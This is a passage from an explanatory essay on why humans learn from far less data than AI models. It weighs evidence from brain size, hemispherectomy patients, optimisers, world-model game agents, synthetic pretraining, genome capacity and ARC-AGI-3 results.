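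The size explanation concerns absolute brain size, so this result supports it. But bees with heavier brains also tend to have bigger bodies, and may cope differently with capture or hunger. The analysis also excluded another 45 bees, from three genera, that ignored the task or didn't finish it.

Selective breeding comes closest to an experiment on brain size. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, report that female guppies bred for large brains outperformed females bred for small ones on a learning task. The paper replies to Healy and Rowe, who had challenged this interpretation. Breeding can also change other traits, such as how motivated a fish is to find food.

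Small brains can learn more than simple associations. *Conceptualization of relative size by honeybees* found that honeybees can learn to choose by relative size, and argues against tying cognitive ability directly to brain size. It also cites a study in which a stingless bee failed a matching task that honeybees can learn, so learning ability can differ a lot even among bees.

Mice are also evidence against the size explanation. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg et al., 2021), mice explored a branching maze with 64 end points, one of which supplied water, and learned the route to it after about ten rewards. A mouse's cortex has roughly 100 billion synapses, fewer than GPT-3 has parameters. Wild mice live in burrows, so mice probably have a good prior for mazes, but their speed can't come from having more connections than current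 AI models.

Brains may also be large for reasons unrelated to learning speed. According to *Why a Bigger Brain?*, a worm explores about a hundredth of a square metre and a honeybee almost ten square kilometres, so the bee has far more to recognise and remember. The chapter also explains that sending information at a higher rate takes disproportionately more space and energy. For example, one of the eye's output cells needs more than twice as much of both to double its information rate. A brain can therefore save energy by using many cells that fire slowly, which may explain some of its size.

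### People with larger and smaller brains

Comparing people with each other, rather than with other species, avoids most of the differences in bodies and senses. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 194 samples totaling 26,764 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between brain volume and IQ. Among healthy people the correlation was 0.24, which means brain volume accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in their scores.

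Three earlier meta-analyses estimated the correlation between brain size and intelligence at between 0.24 and 0.40. To see how much researchers' choices affect the result, Pietschnig and colleagues repeated their own meta-analysis in up to 432 defensible ways, changing which studies they included and how they combined them. The resulting correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. Among healthy people, the correlation was 0.31 for the tests that best capture general ability and 0.19 for the next-best group. The true correlation may be lower than these estimates suggest, because studies that find larger correlations seem more likely to be published.

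Large single samples give similar figures. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* cites a correlation of 0.276 among 18,426 people in UK Biobank, a large health study. *Inferring neurocognition using artificial intelligence on brain MRIs* cites 0.19 between brain volume and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, in 13,608 adults. For the cortex alone, *Brain maps of general cognitive function* found standardised associations of 0.178 with volume and 0.073 with thickness.

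Brain volume is a crude measure of synapse count, because it also includes supporting cells, blood vessels and the insulation around nerve fibres. If volume had a correlation of only 0.5 with synapse count, and was related to IQ only through synapse count, then synapse count would have a correlation of 0.48 with IQ and account for 23 percent of the variation in IQ. Nobody has measured both synapse count and IQ in a large group. Pietschnig and colleagues conclude that neuron numbers alone are unlikely to explain differences in intelligence, but they had no neuron counts.

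Some groups with larger brains don't score higher on intelligence tests. Men have larger brains than women on average, but *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports little or no difference in mean intelligence, and suggests that other features of brain structure compensate for the difference in size. Test designers try to avoid items that favour one sex, which weakens this evidence. People with megalencephaly, a condition that enlarges the brain, typically score below average, according to Medical Xpress' *Larger brains do not lead to high IQs* (2015).

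IQ tests measure ability, not how much experience someone needed to reach it. The original definition of IQ, a child's mental age divided by their actual age and multiplied by 100, allows a rough conversion between the two. If brain size and IQ have a correlation of 0.24, people whose brains are one standard deviation (about 10 percent) larger than average score about 3.6 points higher on average. A ten-year-old who scores 103.6 does as well as an average child of 10.36, who has had about 3.6 percent more experience. This is a generous estimate, because it assumes that brain size causes the whole difference in scores and that the difference comes entirely from learning efficiency.

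The table shows how much text a network would need to keep the same loss after a 10 percent increase in connections and after each of the two reductions discussed below. The amounts are predicted by Hoffmann and colleagues' formula with Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants.

| Change in connections | Compute-optimal network | 100 trillion parameters, 200 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent more | 9 percent less text | 0.03 percent less |
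| One third fewer | 1.6 times as much text | 0.14 percent more |
| Half as many | 2.5 times as much text | 0.25 percent more |

In people, 10 percent more brain volume corresponds to needing roughly 3.5 percent less experience, which is between the two predictions. The weak correlation is therefore not evidence against the laws that the size explanation relies on.

### Children who lose one hemisphere

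Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one half of the brain (hemispherectomy or hemispherotomy) to stop severe epilepsy that drugs can't control. A child who has this surgery must then learn with about half the cortex. *The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children* (Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues, 2004) covers patients who had surgery at Johns Hopkins between 1968 and 1997. The epilepsy was caused by Rasmussen syndrome, an inflammation that destroys one hemisphere, in 37 of them and by abnormal development of the cortex in 27. The patients were 7.2 years old on average at surgery, and according to *Hemihydranencephaly*, their cognitive performance changed little afterwards.

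The small change doesn't mean that the lost hemisphere was useless, because it was already badly damaged. Cleveland Clinic's *Seizure freedom is the best single predictor of functional outcome* reports on 170 children. Before surgery, almost all of them had weakness on one side of the body, and some had problems with vision, thinking or language. The best single predictor of how well they functioned later was whether their seizures had stopped. Surgery can therefore remove many synapses and still help, if it stops the damaged side from disrupting the healthy one.

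Language often recovers, though not completely. *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome* (Varadkar and Tisdall, 2016) describes a Paris study of six children who had their left hemisphere, normally the main one for language, disconnected between ages 4.1 and 8.4. Their verbal comprehension returned to the normal range over three to eight years, while grammar, word repetition and sentence production stayed weak. They had been ill for only 1.2 years on average before surgery. *The role of early immunotherapy in rasmussen's encephalitis*, a review, reports that cognition was stable after surgery in 64 percent of 44 patients. In another group of 40, cognition improved after surgery, and those who kept the language-dominant hemisphere had better language.

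Other patients end up with larger deficits. Bisten, Grün and colleagues (2025), in *Structural White Matter Correlates of the Crowding Effect*, tested 22 people after hemispherotomy. Some showed crowding, in which the remaining hemisphere appears to preserve language at the expense of nonverbal ability. Their median verbal IQ was 85.5 and their median performance (nonverbal) IQ was 64.5, compared with 71.5 and 73.5 for the others. Averaging each group's two medians gives 75 with crowding and 72.5 without it, so the groups seem to have similar overall scores, split differently between verbal and nonverbal ability.

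We would expect crowding if the number of connections limits how much a brain can learn. But these patients had epilepsy for a median of 9.2 years before surgery, and some had the operation as adults. The study also excluded nine people who couldn't complete the brain scans, so the full group may have had lower scores.

By the same rough conversion, an IQ of about 73 means needing nearly 40 percent more experience than average. A compute-optimal network that lost half its parameters would need 150 percent more text, and a brain-sized network trained on a person's words would need 0.25 percent more. The observed deficit is again between these two figures, and years of seizures probably caused much of it.

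People born with only one working hemisphere provide a comparison without surgery. *Hemihydranencephaly*, a paper on a rare condition in which one hemisphere is almost entirely missing at birth, reports that most patients in published cases could keep learning many kinds of task. However, doctors may be more likely to publish cases with surprisingly good outcomes.

The type of tissue matters as well as the amount. *Functional Resilience of the Neural Visual Recognition System Post-Pediatric Occipitotemporal Resection* found that people who had lost part of the visual cortex in childhood had trouble recognising faces and objects but not words, possibly because words normally depend on one hemisphere while faces and objects use both.

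These patients show that a person can learn language with about half the usual cortex, from roughly the usual amount of experience. They can't show that size is unimportant, because one hemisphere still has about 75 trillion synapses, 27 times Kimi K3's parameter count. The remaining hemisphere might also keep synapses that it would otherwise have lost during development.

### Losing synapses while learning

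Children become much better learners over the same years in which the frontal cortex loses its early surplus of synapses, which peaks at about 50 percent above the adult level. Some studies found that the loss continues into the twenties. The total number of synapses initially falls less steeply than synaptic density because the cortex is still growing.

A young brain's surplus connections could be useful because the brain can discover which ones work and discard the rest. Researchers can often remove most of a trained network's parameters with little loss in performance, but a small network trained from scratch usually does worse. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin found in 2018 that small networks could match the large network if they kept its best connections and began training from the same starting values. The Stanford ensembles also gained more from extra parameters during learning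 than afterwards.

But a 50 percent surplus could save only a modest amount of data. If a compute-optimal network lost a third of its parameters before training, it would need 1.6 times as much text. At the brain's ratio of data to size, the formula predicts almost no difference. Children don't learn everything faster than adults either. Branwen argues that an adult who studies a language for hours a day won't need 18 years to reach native proficiency, and that children do better mostly because they put in more time and don't mind making mistakes. But adults already know one language, and late learners often keep an accent and make grammatical errors.

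On the other reading, it matters which connections a brain has, not how many. Removing a synapse can be a form of learning, because it records that the connection was unhelpful. Too many synapses may also do harm, as Raman and colleagues' noise limit would predict. People with fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of intellectual disability, tend to have unusually many immature contact points on their neurons, although the mutation has other effects.

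Evidence from normal development can't distinguish between these readings, because children lose synapses in the same years that they gain experience and their nerve fibres become faster.

### Whether a shallow slope saves the size explanation

A defender of the synapse explanation can reply that size has a small effect in artificial networks too. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only about 5 percent, even with unlimited text. Healthy adults' brains differ in size by much less than a factor of two, so a correlation of 0.24 is about what we should expect, especially since volume is a rough measure of synapse count.

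Weak correlations don't refute the size explanation, as the reply says, but a shallow slope limits how much size can explain. If a 10 percent larger brain needs 3.5 percent less experience, and the same proportion holds at every size, a tenfold larger brain needs about 2.4 times less. The middle estimate of the brain's size, 54 times that of Kimi K3, would reduce the experience needed about 4.4-fold. The corrected language formula gave a similar reduction, about fivefold, for enlarging a frontier model to brain size, though the conversion from IQ is too crude for the agreement to mean much. Both reductions are well below the smallest plausible gap in sample efficiency between people and models, which is about a hundredfold.

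Sample efficiency could rise steeply with size in brains smaller than ours and level off near human size. Differences between people, and even the loss of one hemisphere, would then reveal little about the steep part. Smaller animals fall in that range. A macaque's cortex probably has several trillion synapses, about as many as the largest current models have parameters. Macaques do learn less than people, and a steep slope could be part of the reason. But a macaque learns to find food, climb and recognise the members of its group within a few years, without anything like a frontier model's training data, and a mouse learns a maze with fewer cortical synapses than GPT-3 has parameters. So having more connections than current models isn't what makes these animals efficient learners.

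## Experiments that test learning methods and built-in knowledge

If size doesn't explain why macaques and mice learn efficiently, a better learning method or built-in knowledge might. Researchers have tested such possibilities by keeping a network's size roughly fixed and changing its learning method, its training data or the knowledge it starts with.

### Learning rules

Most neuroscientists doubt that the brain uses backpropagation. The method sends errors backwards along a path that needs the same connection strengths as the forward path. The network also has to alternate between passing signals forward and passing errors back, with all its layers synchronized. The brain has no known obvious counterpart to either requirement, so it may use a different learning rule, possibly one that needs fewer examples.

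In a 2023 interview with MIT Technology Review, Geoffrey Hinton explained why he suspected that the brain's learning rule is worse than backpropagation. He said GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person, with at most about a hundredth as many connections. But this compares knowledge per connection, while sample efficiency is knowledge per example. Backpropagation could be excellent at packing a vast amount of text into few connections and still be poor at learning from few examples.

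Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) tested a more brain-like learning rule, prospective configuration, in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, published in *Nature Neuroscience*. Backpropagation changes a network's connections first, which then changes its activity. In prospective configuration, the activity first settles into the pattern that the network should have produced, and the connections then change to make that pattern more likely.

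In one example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day its ear is injured and it hears nothing. Backpropagation weakens the connections that led it to expect the sound, including some that also led it to expect the smell, so the bear would partly unlearn the smell. With prospective configuration, the network settles into a state that predicts the smell but not the sound before any connection changes, so the bear still expects to smell salmon.

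In simulations, networks with this rule learned better than networks with backpropagation when examples came one at a time, when examples were few, and when the task kept changing, all conditions that animals face. But the networks were small, the tasks were easy, and the network needs many steps to settle on each example. Interference between memories is also less of a problem for language models, which average over a large batch of text before each update. No brain-like rule has yet matched backpropagation in training large language models, so the evidence that such a rule would save data at that scale is weak.

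### Better optimisers

Engineers have made more measurable progress by keeping backpropagation and improving the optimiser, the procedure that turns the directions backpropagation computes into changes to the parameters. The standard optimiser, AdamW, scales the change to each parameter separately. Muon, introduced in 2024, adjusts a whole table of connection strengths together. The raw update to such a table usually has a few strong directions and many weak ones. Muon makes their sizes more equal, so the network also learns from the weak ones.

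*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), a study by the company Essential AI, compares the optimisers Muon and AdamW on language models of up to 4 billion parameters. To reach a loss of 3.2 on web text, networks with 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters all needed about 2 billion more tokens with AdamW than with Muon. Because this gap was nearly the same at each size, Muon's saving seems to be separate from any effect of network size. Muon also kept its advantage with very large batches.

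Other studies measure the advantage in computation or time. *Muon* (2025) reports that networks trained with Muon reached any given loss with 48 to 52 percent of the computation that AdamW needed, which means roughly half the text for networks of equal size. *AdaMuon* (2025) describes a refinement of Muon that reached the same loss in 30.8 percent less time than Adam, a close relative of AdamW, but only 2.9 percent less time than Muon.

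*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares two optimisers, Muon and AdamW, at equal data and at equal training time. Its paired tests started both from identical networks, trained on either language or image recognition. At equal data, Muon did better in every main comparison. At equal training time, Muon still did better on images, but AdamW did better on language because Muon's own calculations took up more than half of the training time. Muon was also harder to set up. With settings picked at random from the researchers' list, it fell further short of its best result than AdamW did of its own.

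So a better optimiser can reduce the text needed for training by up to about half, though it doesn't always save time. It would narrow the gap between people and current models by less than that, because some of those models already use one. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon and still used 15.5 trillion tokens.

### Planning with a learned model of the world

World models have improved sample efficiency much more, mostly in games. EfficientZero V2, an agent that uses a world model, turns each screen of an Atari game into a compact internal state. Its network predicts the next state and the reward for any action, proposes promising actions, and estimates future reward. Before each move, the agent picks eight candidate actions, tries them out over 16 imagined steps in total, and plays the best one. It then trains itself to propose that action directly next time. It also searches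 again from old game positions with its improved model, so it can still learn from early games it played badly.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared their agent, EfficientZero V2, with other agents after two hours of play on each of 26 games. A score of 0 matches random play and 1 matches a professional human tester.

| Agent | Learned model of the game | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
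| MuZero | searches ahead with it | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| SPR | none used for planning | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| DreamerV3 | practises inside it | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| EfficientZero | searches ahead with it | 1.95 | 1.09 |
| BBF | none used for planning | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero V2 | searches ahead with it | 2.43 | 1.29 |

A learned model isn't enough, since MuZero has one and came near the bottom. One important difference is that MuZero's model learns mainly from rewards, which are rare in many games. EfficientZero also compares its predicted next state with the actual one, so it learns from every frame. BBF, which does no planning but uses a larger network and a similar prediction task, did almost as well on the mean. Wang and colleagues report that their agent used fewer parameters than BBF and updated its network less often.

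*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, an agent that came close to the performance of the older agent DQN, which had trained on 500 times as much play. DQN wasn't designed to save data, though, so the gap partly reflects how inefficiently DQN used it.

The averages also overstate EfficientZero V2's performance. It beat the human tester on 15 of the 26 games, and four of them (Breakout, Demon Attack, Asterix and Krull) account for almost two-thirds of its total score. In Private Eye, it scored about 100 points to the tester's 69,571. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, it scored nothing. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) explains that Freeway is hard for a beginner that acts at random because the reward comes only after a complete crossing, which random moves almost never achieve. DyMoDreamer is a newer world-model agent, but its mean of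 1.57 and median of 0.71 are below those of EfficientZero V2.

The human scores are also a fairly weak basis for comparison. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) notes that they are fixed reference values from early work on DQN, which later studies reuse without testing people again.

Many of the failures involve long-term planning. DreamerV3 imagines 15 steps ahead, which is about one second of Atari play. A person playing Private Eye thinks in larger units, such as "go back to the bank". Some researchers think this ability to plan in coarse steps, called temporal abstraction, is crucial to how people learn from little experience. Most current world-model agents predict one small action at a time.

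World models save samples by using more computation. At the settings Wang and colleagues used, the agent revisits an average moment of play about 256 times and searches 16 imagined steps each time, which comes to roughly 4,000 imagined steps for each real one. Steven Byrnes's objection to ignoring imagined play applies here, because a person has no time to relive each second of a game 256 times. The computing is still affordable. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports that a different world-model agent trained in about 3.5 hours per game on a machine with consumer graphics cards.

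### Learning Minecraft from recordings

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained an agent called Dreamer 4 on recordings of paid Minecraft players, without letting it play the real game during training. The recordings totalled 2,541 hours, or about five months of 16-hour days. The agent's world model first learned to predict the video. The agent then learned to imitate the players on useful tasks, and finally practised inside the world model, which predicted the results of its actions.

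In 1,000 hour-long games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90 percent of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29 percent of the time, and found a diamond 0.7 percent of the time. No earlier agent had found diamonds after learning only from recordings. Experienced players need 20 minutes on average to find one.

VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent, used 270,000 hours of YouTube video, about a hundred times as much as Dreamer 4, and rarely got past making sticks. The world model can't be credited with the whole difference, because VPT had to guess which keys the YouTube players had pressed, while Dreamer 4's recordings included them. A plain imitator that Hafner and colleagues trained on the same recordings also beat VPT. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe almost three times as often as an agent built on Gemma 3, a general model that had trained on far more data, and this comparison is a fairer measure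 of what the new method added.

Dreamer 4 also needed little information about the players' actions. When it had key presses for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, its predictions were nearly as good as when it had them for every hour, and by one measure equally good. It could largely predict the effects of actions in parts of the game where it had never seen key presses. A child may similarly learn a great deal by watching and need only a little practice to connect what they learned with their own movements. But training Dreamer 4, which has 2 billion parameters, took 256 to 1,024 specialised chips.

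### Getting more out of a fixed text

A language model can also train on text that it or another program generates. Ordinary training treats each document as unrelated to the rest, so it makes little use of the fact that two articles may express the same idea. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), Yang and colleagues searched a collection of text for pairs of documents on similar subjects. They trained a network to write one document of each pair from the other, which required it to learn what the two had in common. They then used this network to write new documents from the whole collection, and trained a language model on the original and new documents together.

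With models of 3 and 6 billion parameters trained on up to a trillion tokens, this method worked better than repeating the original text. It gave up to about 60 percent of the improvement in question answering that Yang and colleagues got from 20 times as much real text. If scores rise with the logarithm of the amount of text, that is roughly equivalent to having six times as much text. The method needs extra computation for the search, the second network and the writing.

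Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, trained a Llama-style network to predict cellular automata before it saw any language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change step by step according to a local rule. The researchers generated many grids, each from a different random rule, and discarded those that were too simple or pure noise. To predict well, the network had to work out the hidden rule from the steps so far and apply it to the next.

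After about 160 million tokens of this practice, the network learned ordinary text, mathematics or code 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. Ten times as much practice on web text gave a smaller benefit. Most of the gain disappeared when Lee and colleagues reset the network's attention layers, which weight earlier parts of a sequence by relevance. So a short program can give a network a useful prior for language without containing any language. This matters for the argument about evolution because whatever a genome gives the brain must also be compact.

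### What people know before they start

Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people depend on prior knowledge by removing familiar cues from a video game. The original was a simple platform game with ladders, spikes and a key, which people finished in under two minutes. Some altered versions replaced objects with plain blocks or made functionally similar things look different. Others added distracting blocks or textures that made it hard to see what mattered, or turned gravity sideways.

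Each change slowed people down. When Dubey and colleagues hid the main cues about objects together, people took more than 20 minutes, over ten times as long as with the cues visible. Many explored almost at random and memorised sequences of moves. An artificial agent that sought out novelty was mostly unaffected by the same kinds of changes in a smaller game, because it started without knowledge such as what ladders are for. It did worse when similar things no longer looked alike.

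The tenfold figure probably underestimates how much prior knowledge helps in this game, because even in the hardest version people could still see shapes, move around a space and expect objects to persist. But the experiment doesn't separate evolved knowledge from knowledge gained in childhood, such as the fact that keys open doors. If people learned most of these cues in a few years of ordinary life, we still have to explain how they learned so much from so little.

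Tsividis and colleagues (2021) built such knowledge in by hand, in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. Their agent, EMPA, is built with the assumptions that a game has objects of various kinds, that contact between objects has consequences, and that there are goals. It learns each game's rules by playing, chooses actions that test uncertain rules, and plans with what it has learned. On 90 Atari-style games, it learned about as fast as people, in minutes of play, while standard deep-learning agents needed far more play. EMPA has no large neural network, so in these games its built-in knowledge made one unnecessary.

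A standard result in learning theory explains how that can happen. A learner choosing among H possible rules, one of which is correct, needs roughly

examples ≈ ln(H) / ε

to get its error rate down to ε, plus a small allowance for bad luck. Suppose it takes 1,000 yes-or-no choices to pick out the right rule. H is then 2^1000, and reaching an error of 10 percent takes about 6,900 examples. If the learner's concepts reduce the description to ten choices, it needs about 70. The hundredfold saving comes from having the right vocabulary before the lesson begins.

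A strong objection to treating EMPA as a model of human learning is that its builders wrote the games in a language of objects, collisions and goals, and gave the agent much the same concepts. It therefore searched a small set of possibilities that was sure to contain the answer. In the discussion of the LessWrong post that argues for several ordinary causes of the gap, participants disagreed about what this proves. One view was that a result without deep learning is not evidence about deep learning's sample efficiency. The other was that if a known method reaches human speed once it has human assumptions, much of human efficiency must come from those assumptions. The second view is right about these games, but it has not been shown that a few general concepts would help as much in learning language or medicine.

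### What a genome can hold

Evolution is the obvious source of built-in knowledge, and it drew on far more experience than any individual has. Patel objects in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the genome is too small to hold the result of pre-training. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which only 1 to 2 percent codes for proteins, against terabytes for a frontier model. The genome is even smaller than he says, about 750 megabytes, because each of its 3 billion base pairs is one of four letters, or two bits.

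Specifying the brain's 150 trillion synapses would take about 2,700 trillion bits, assuming roughly 13 bits for each synapse's choice of partner and 4.7 for its strength. That is over 400,000 times the capacity of the genome, so evolution can't have set our synapses one by one.

Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, accepts this but draws a different conclusion. Since the genome can't list the connections, it must contain rules for making them, and he argues that these rules provide a lot of innate ability. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are ready to hunt as soon as they hatch. He suggests that the genome's limited capacity may even be useful, because it forces evolution to keep only what works generally.

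The genome's 750 megabytes could hold about 1.5 billion parameters at four bits each, enough for GPT-2, although the genome also has to describe the rest of the body. That is too little to encode a frontier model, but it could still encode an architecture, learning rules and biases that make certain things easy to learn. The cellular automata results show that a compact prior can speed up language learning at least a little.

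Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist whom Patel interviewed, thinks the most important thing evolution produced was a set of reward signals. A newborn that finds faces and voices interesting will look and listen in the right places, and drives that appear later, such as curiosity, steer the child toward things worth learning. A reward signal takes far less space to encode than the knowledge it leads to.

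Experiments with games partly support this idea. DeepMind's Agent57, which received extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, was the first agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari games in a common benchmark, including Montezuma's Revenge, where points are very rare. Novelty rewards made the hardest games learnable, but the agent still needed tens of billions of frames, or years of play, to learn them. A better-chosen set of drives might help more, but designers would have to discover drives that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to develop.

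### Learning a new skill after training

The comparison with evolution also doesn't explain why trained models still learn slowly. If trillions of tokens of text merely bring a model up to a newborn's starting point, it should then learn like a person, but Patel argues that it doesn't. Companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples and grading rules for each new professional skill. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning may try each problem hundreds or thousands of times. A person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough for AI to do complex, open-ended work with one.

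The amount of data companies use differs somewhat from the amount models need, because developers want reliability across millions of users and, until recently, had little reason to economise on examples. But a hundredfold difference in the data for a single skill is hard to explain by those reasons alone.

The main reply is that trained models do learn quickly when the new information is in their prompt. A model can often use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once. Hinton made a similar point in 2023, saying that people's advantage in learning speed disappears when they are compared with a large model that has already been trained. But the model does not retain the information once the prompt is gone unless developers train it into the parameters, which takes a lot of data. People seem to both learn and retain new information from the same few examples.

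*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test that measures learning speed directly. Players must discover the rules and goals of small, turn-based games without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people who are also new to the game. The best frontier model scored about 0.5 out of 100 when the test came out in March 2026. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) collects later results on games that aren't public. Those results use the test's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game.

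| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.17 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.71 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78 |

These are striking gains in about half a year, and they weaken any claim that today's models can't learn a new task from little experience. But they don't show why the models learn quickly. All of the models had first trained on enormous amounts of text, and developers could practise on the public games before facing the private ones. The test counts actions but not reasoning, so a model may reason at great length before each move. Developers don't publish the models' sizes, and the amount of computation behind each score differs.

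The harness also affects scores. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.71 to 99.9 when the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, let it use OpenAI's system for managing long contexts. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* also describes Kepler, a harness in which the model writes its theory of the game as a program and checks it against what has happened. With Kepler, Claude Opus 5 reached 100 on all 25 public games. This was a replay after development on those same games, so it doesn't measure performance on games seen for the first time.

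*Tycho* (2026) reports on another system that writes programs as world models. On the levels it completed, one version used 57 percent as many actions as the official human baseline, but another version finished four more levels. These systems look for explicit rules, as EMPA does, but they use vocabulary the language model learned in training instead of being given the game's vocabulary.

In *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating prior knowledge from learning. Their network, WARC, has 35 million parameters and predicts the next frame of an ARC-AGI-3 game. For each of 69 rules in 20 games (for example, that a certain tile rotates any piece placed on it), they counted how many times the network had seen the rule applied before it could predict the result.

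| Version | Average accuracy on the cells that a rule changes | Rules it learned reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on other games, no learning in the new one | 18.4% | about 1 in 7 |
| No earlier training, learning in the new game | 35.0% | about half |
| Trained on other games and learning in the new one | 69.1% | about 4 in 5 |

All three versions are the same size. Earlier training roughly doubled the accuracy of a network that was learning on the spot, but without that learning it was nearly useless for new rules. The full version learned half of the rules within about 80 exposures, during a single play of the game. It updated all its parameters 20 times after every move, using both recent and older moves. A person would probably need to see a tile turn a piece only two or three times, although Onoda and colleagues didn't test people.

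Predicting a game's rules was a small part of playing it well. Using WARC to choose among moves raised a simple exploration program's score on the public games only from 0.15 to 0.46 out of 100. The program had no good way to work out the goal.

### Whether a major algorithm is missing

Steven Byrnes thinks that current AI lacks a major learning algorithm, probably a form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which the learner plans with a general model of the world and keeps improving it. His strongest evidence is that no known general algorithm could learn to drive as a teenager does, even with the same experience beforehand. He also thinks that the cortex runs much the same learning algorithm everywhere, so researchers would need to discover one algorithm rather than hundreds.

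He expects this algorithm to save computation as well as data. He guesses that human-level AI will need only "one consumer gaming GPU", the kind of chip in a home computer, even for training from scratch. He bases that estimate mainly on his view of what the brain computes, not on its sample efficiency, so it could be wrong even if the brain does have a far more data-efficient algorithm.

The LessWrong post he was answering argues that known factors are enough to explain the gap: people start with strong priors and rich senses, have larger networks, and learn with world models and well-chosen rewards. Each factor explains more in some cases than others, and no single one has to explain the whole gap. The post agrees that language models lack a general world model for planning, partly because running a piece of code to see whether it works takes fewer resources and is more accurate than imagining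 the result. It argues that human-like learning will probably need at least a thousand times more computation than a gaming chip can provide, because most known ways to save data use more computation.

Both sides expect progress from world models and continual learning, but they disagree partly about whether a system that combined them across every domain would count as the missing new algorithm or as engineering with known parts. The more substantive disagreement is about whether the gains in sample efficiency seen in games will carry over to open-ended subjects. In Atari, a learned model, replay and search together reduced the play needed by a factor of hundreds. But a game has a few rules and a score, and nobody has shown a comparable reduction in language, where measured gains from better methods with fixed text are mostly between 1.5-fold and sixfold.

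Byrnes's argument from absence has a weakness too. No company has built a system that learns to drive like a teenager, but that could mean either that nobody knows how or that such a system would cost too much and wouldn't fit in a car. The post leans toward the second explanation for driving, though it acknowledges that some algorithmic ideas are still missing. For language, the post's case depends on several partial savings multiplying together, and nobody has tested the combination.

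The savings below are measured against different baselines, and they partly overlap because several depend on reusing the same experience many times. Multiplying them together would exaggerate the total.

| Factor | Measured saving | Setting | Added computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-like learning rule | Better learning from few examples, no figure at large scale | Small simulated networks | Many settling steps for every example |
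| Muon instead of AdamW | Up to about twofold | Language models of up to 4 billion parameters | Small with large batches, but over half of training time in one test |
| World model, replay and search | About 500-fold against DQN | Atari, two hours per game | Roughly 4,000 imagined steps per real step for EfficientZero V2 |
| Practice inside a world model | About 100-fold fewer hours than VPT, partly from better recordings | Minecraft, 2,541 hours of recordings | Training on 256 to 1,024 specialised chips |
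| Invented documents | Perhaps sixfold, by a rough conversion | Models of 3 and 6 billion parameters | A second network, plus search and writing |
| Practice on cellular automata | 1.4- to 1.6-fold faster learning | Llama-style language model | About 160 million extra tokens |
| Familiar visual cues | More than tenfold in playing time | People playing one platform game | None during play |
| Built-in concepts of objects and goals | From far slower than people to about human speed | 90 Atari-style games | Search over possible rules and plans |
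| Earlier training on other games | Accuracy on new rules rises from 35 to 69 percent, no data factor | 35-million-parameter network on ARC-AGI-3 games | Training on recordings of the other games |
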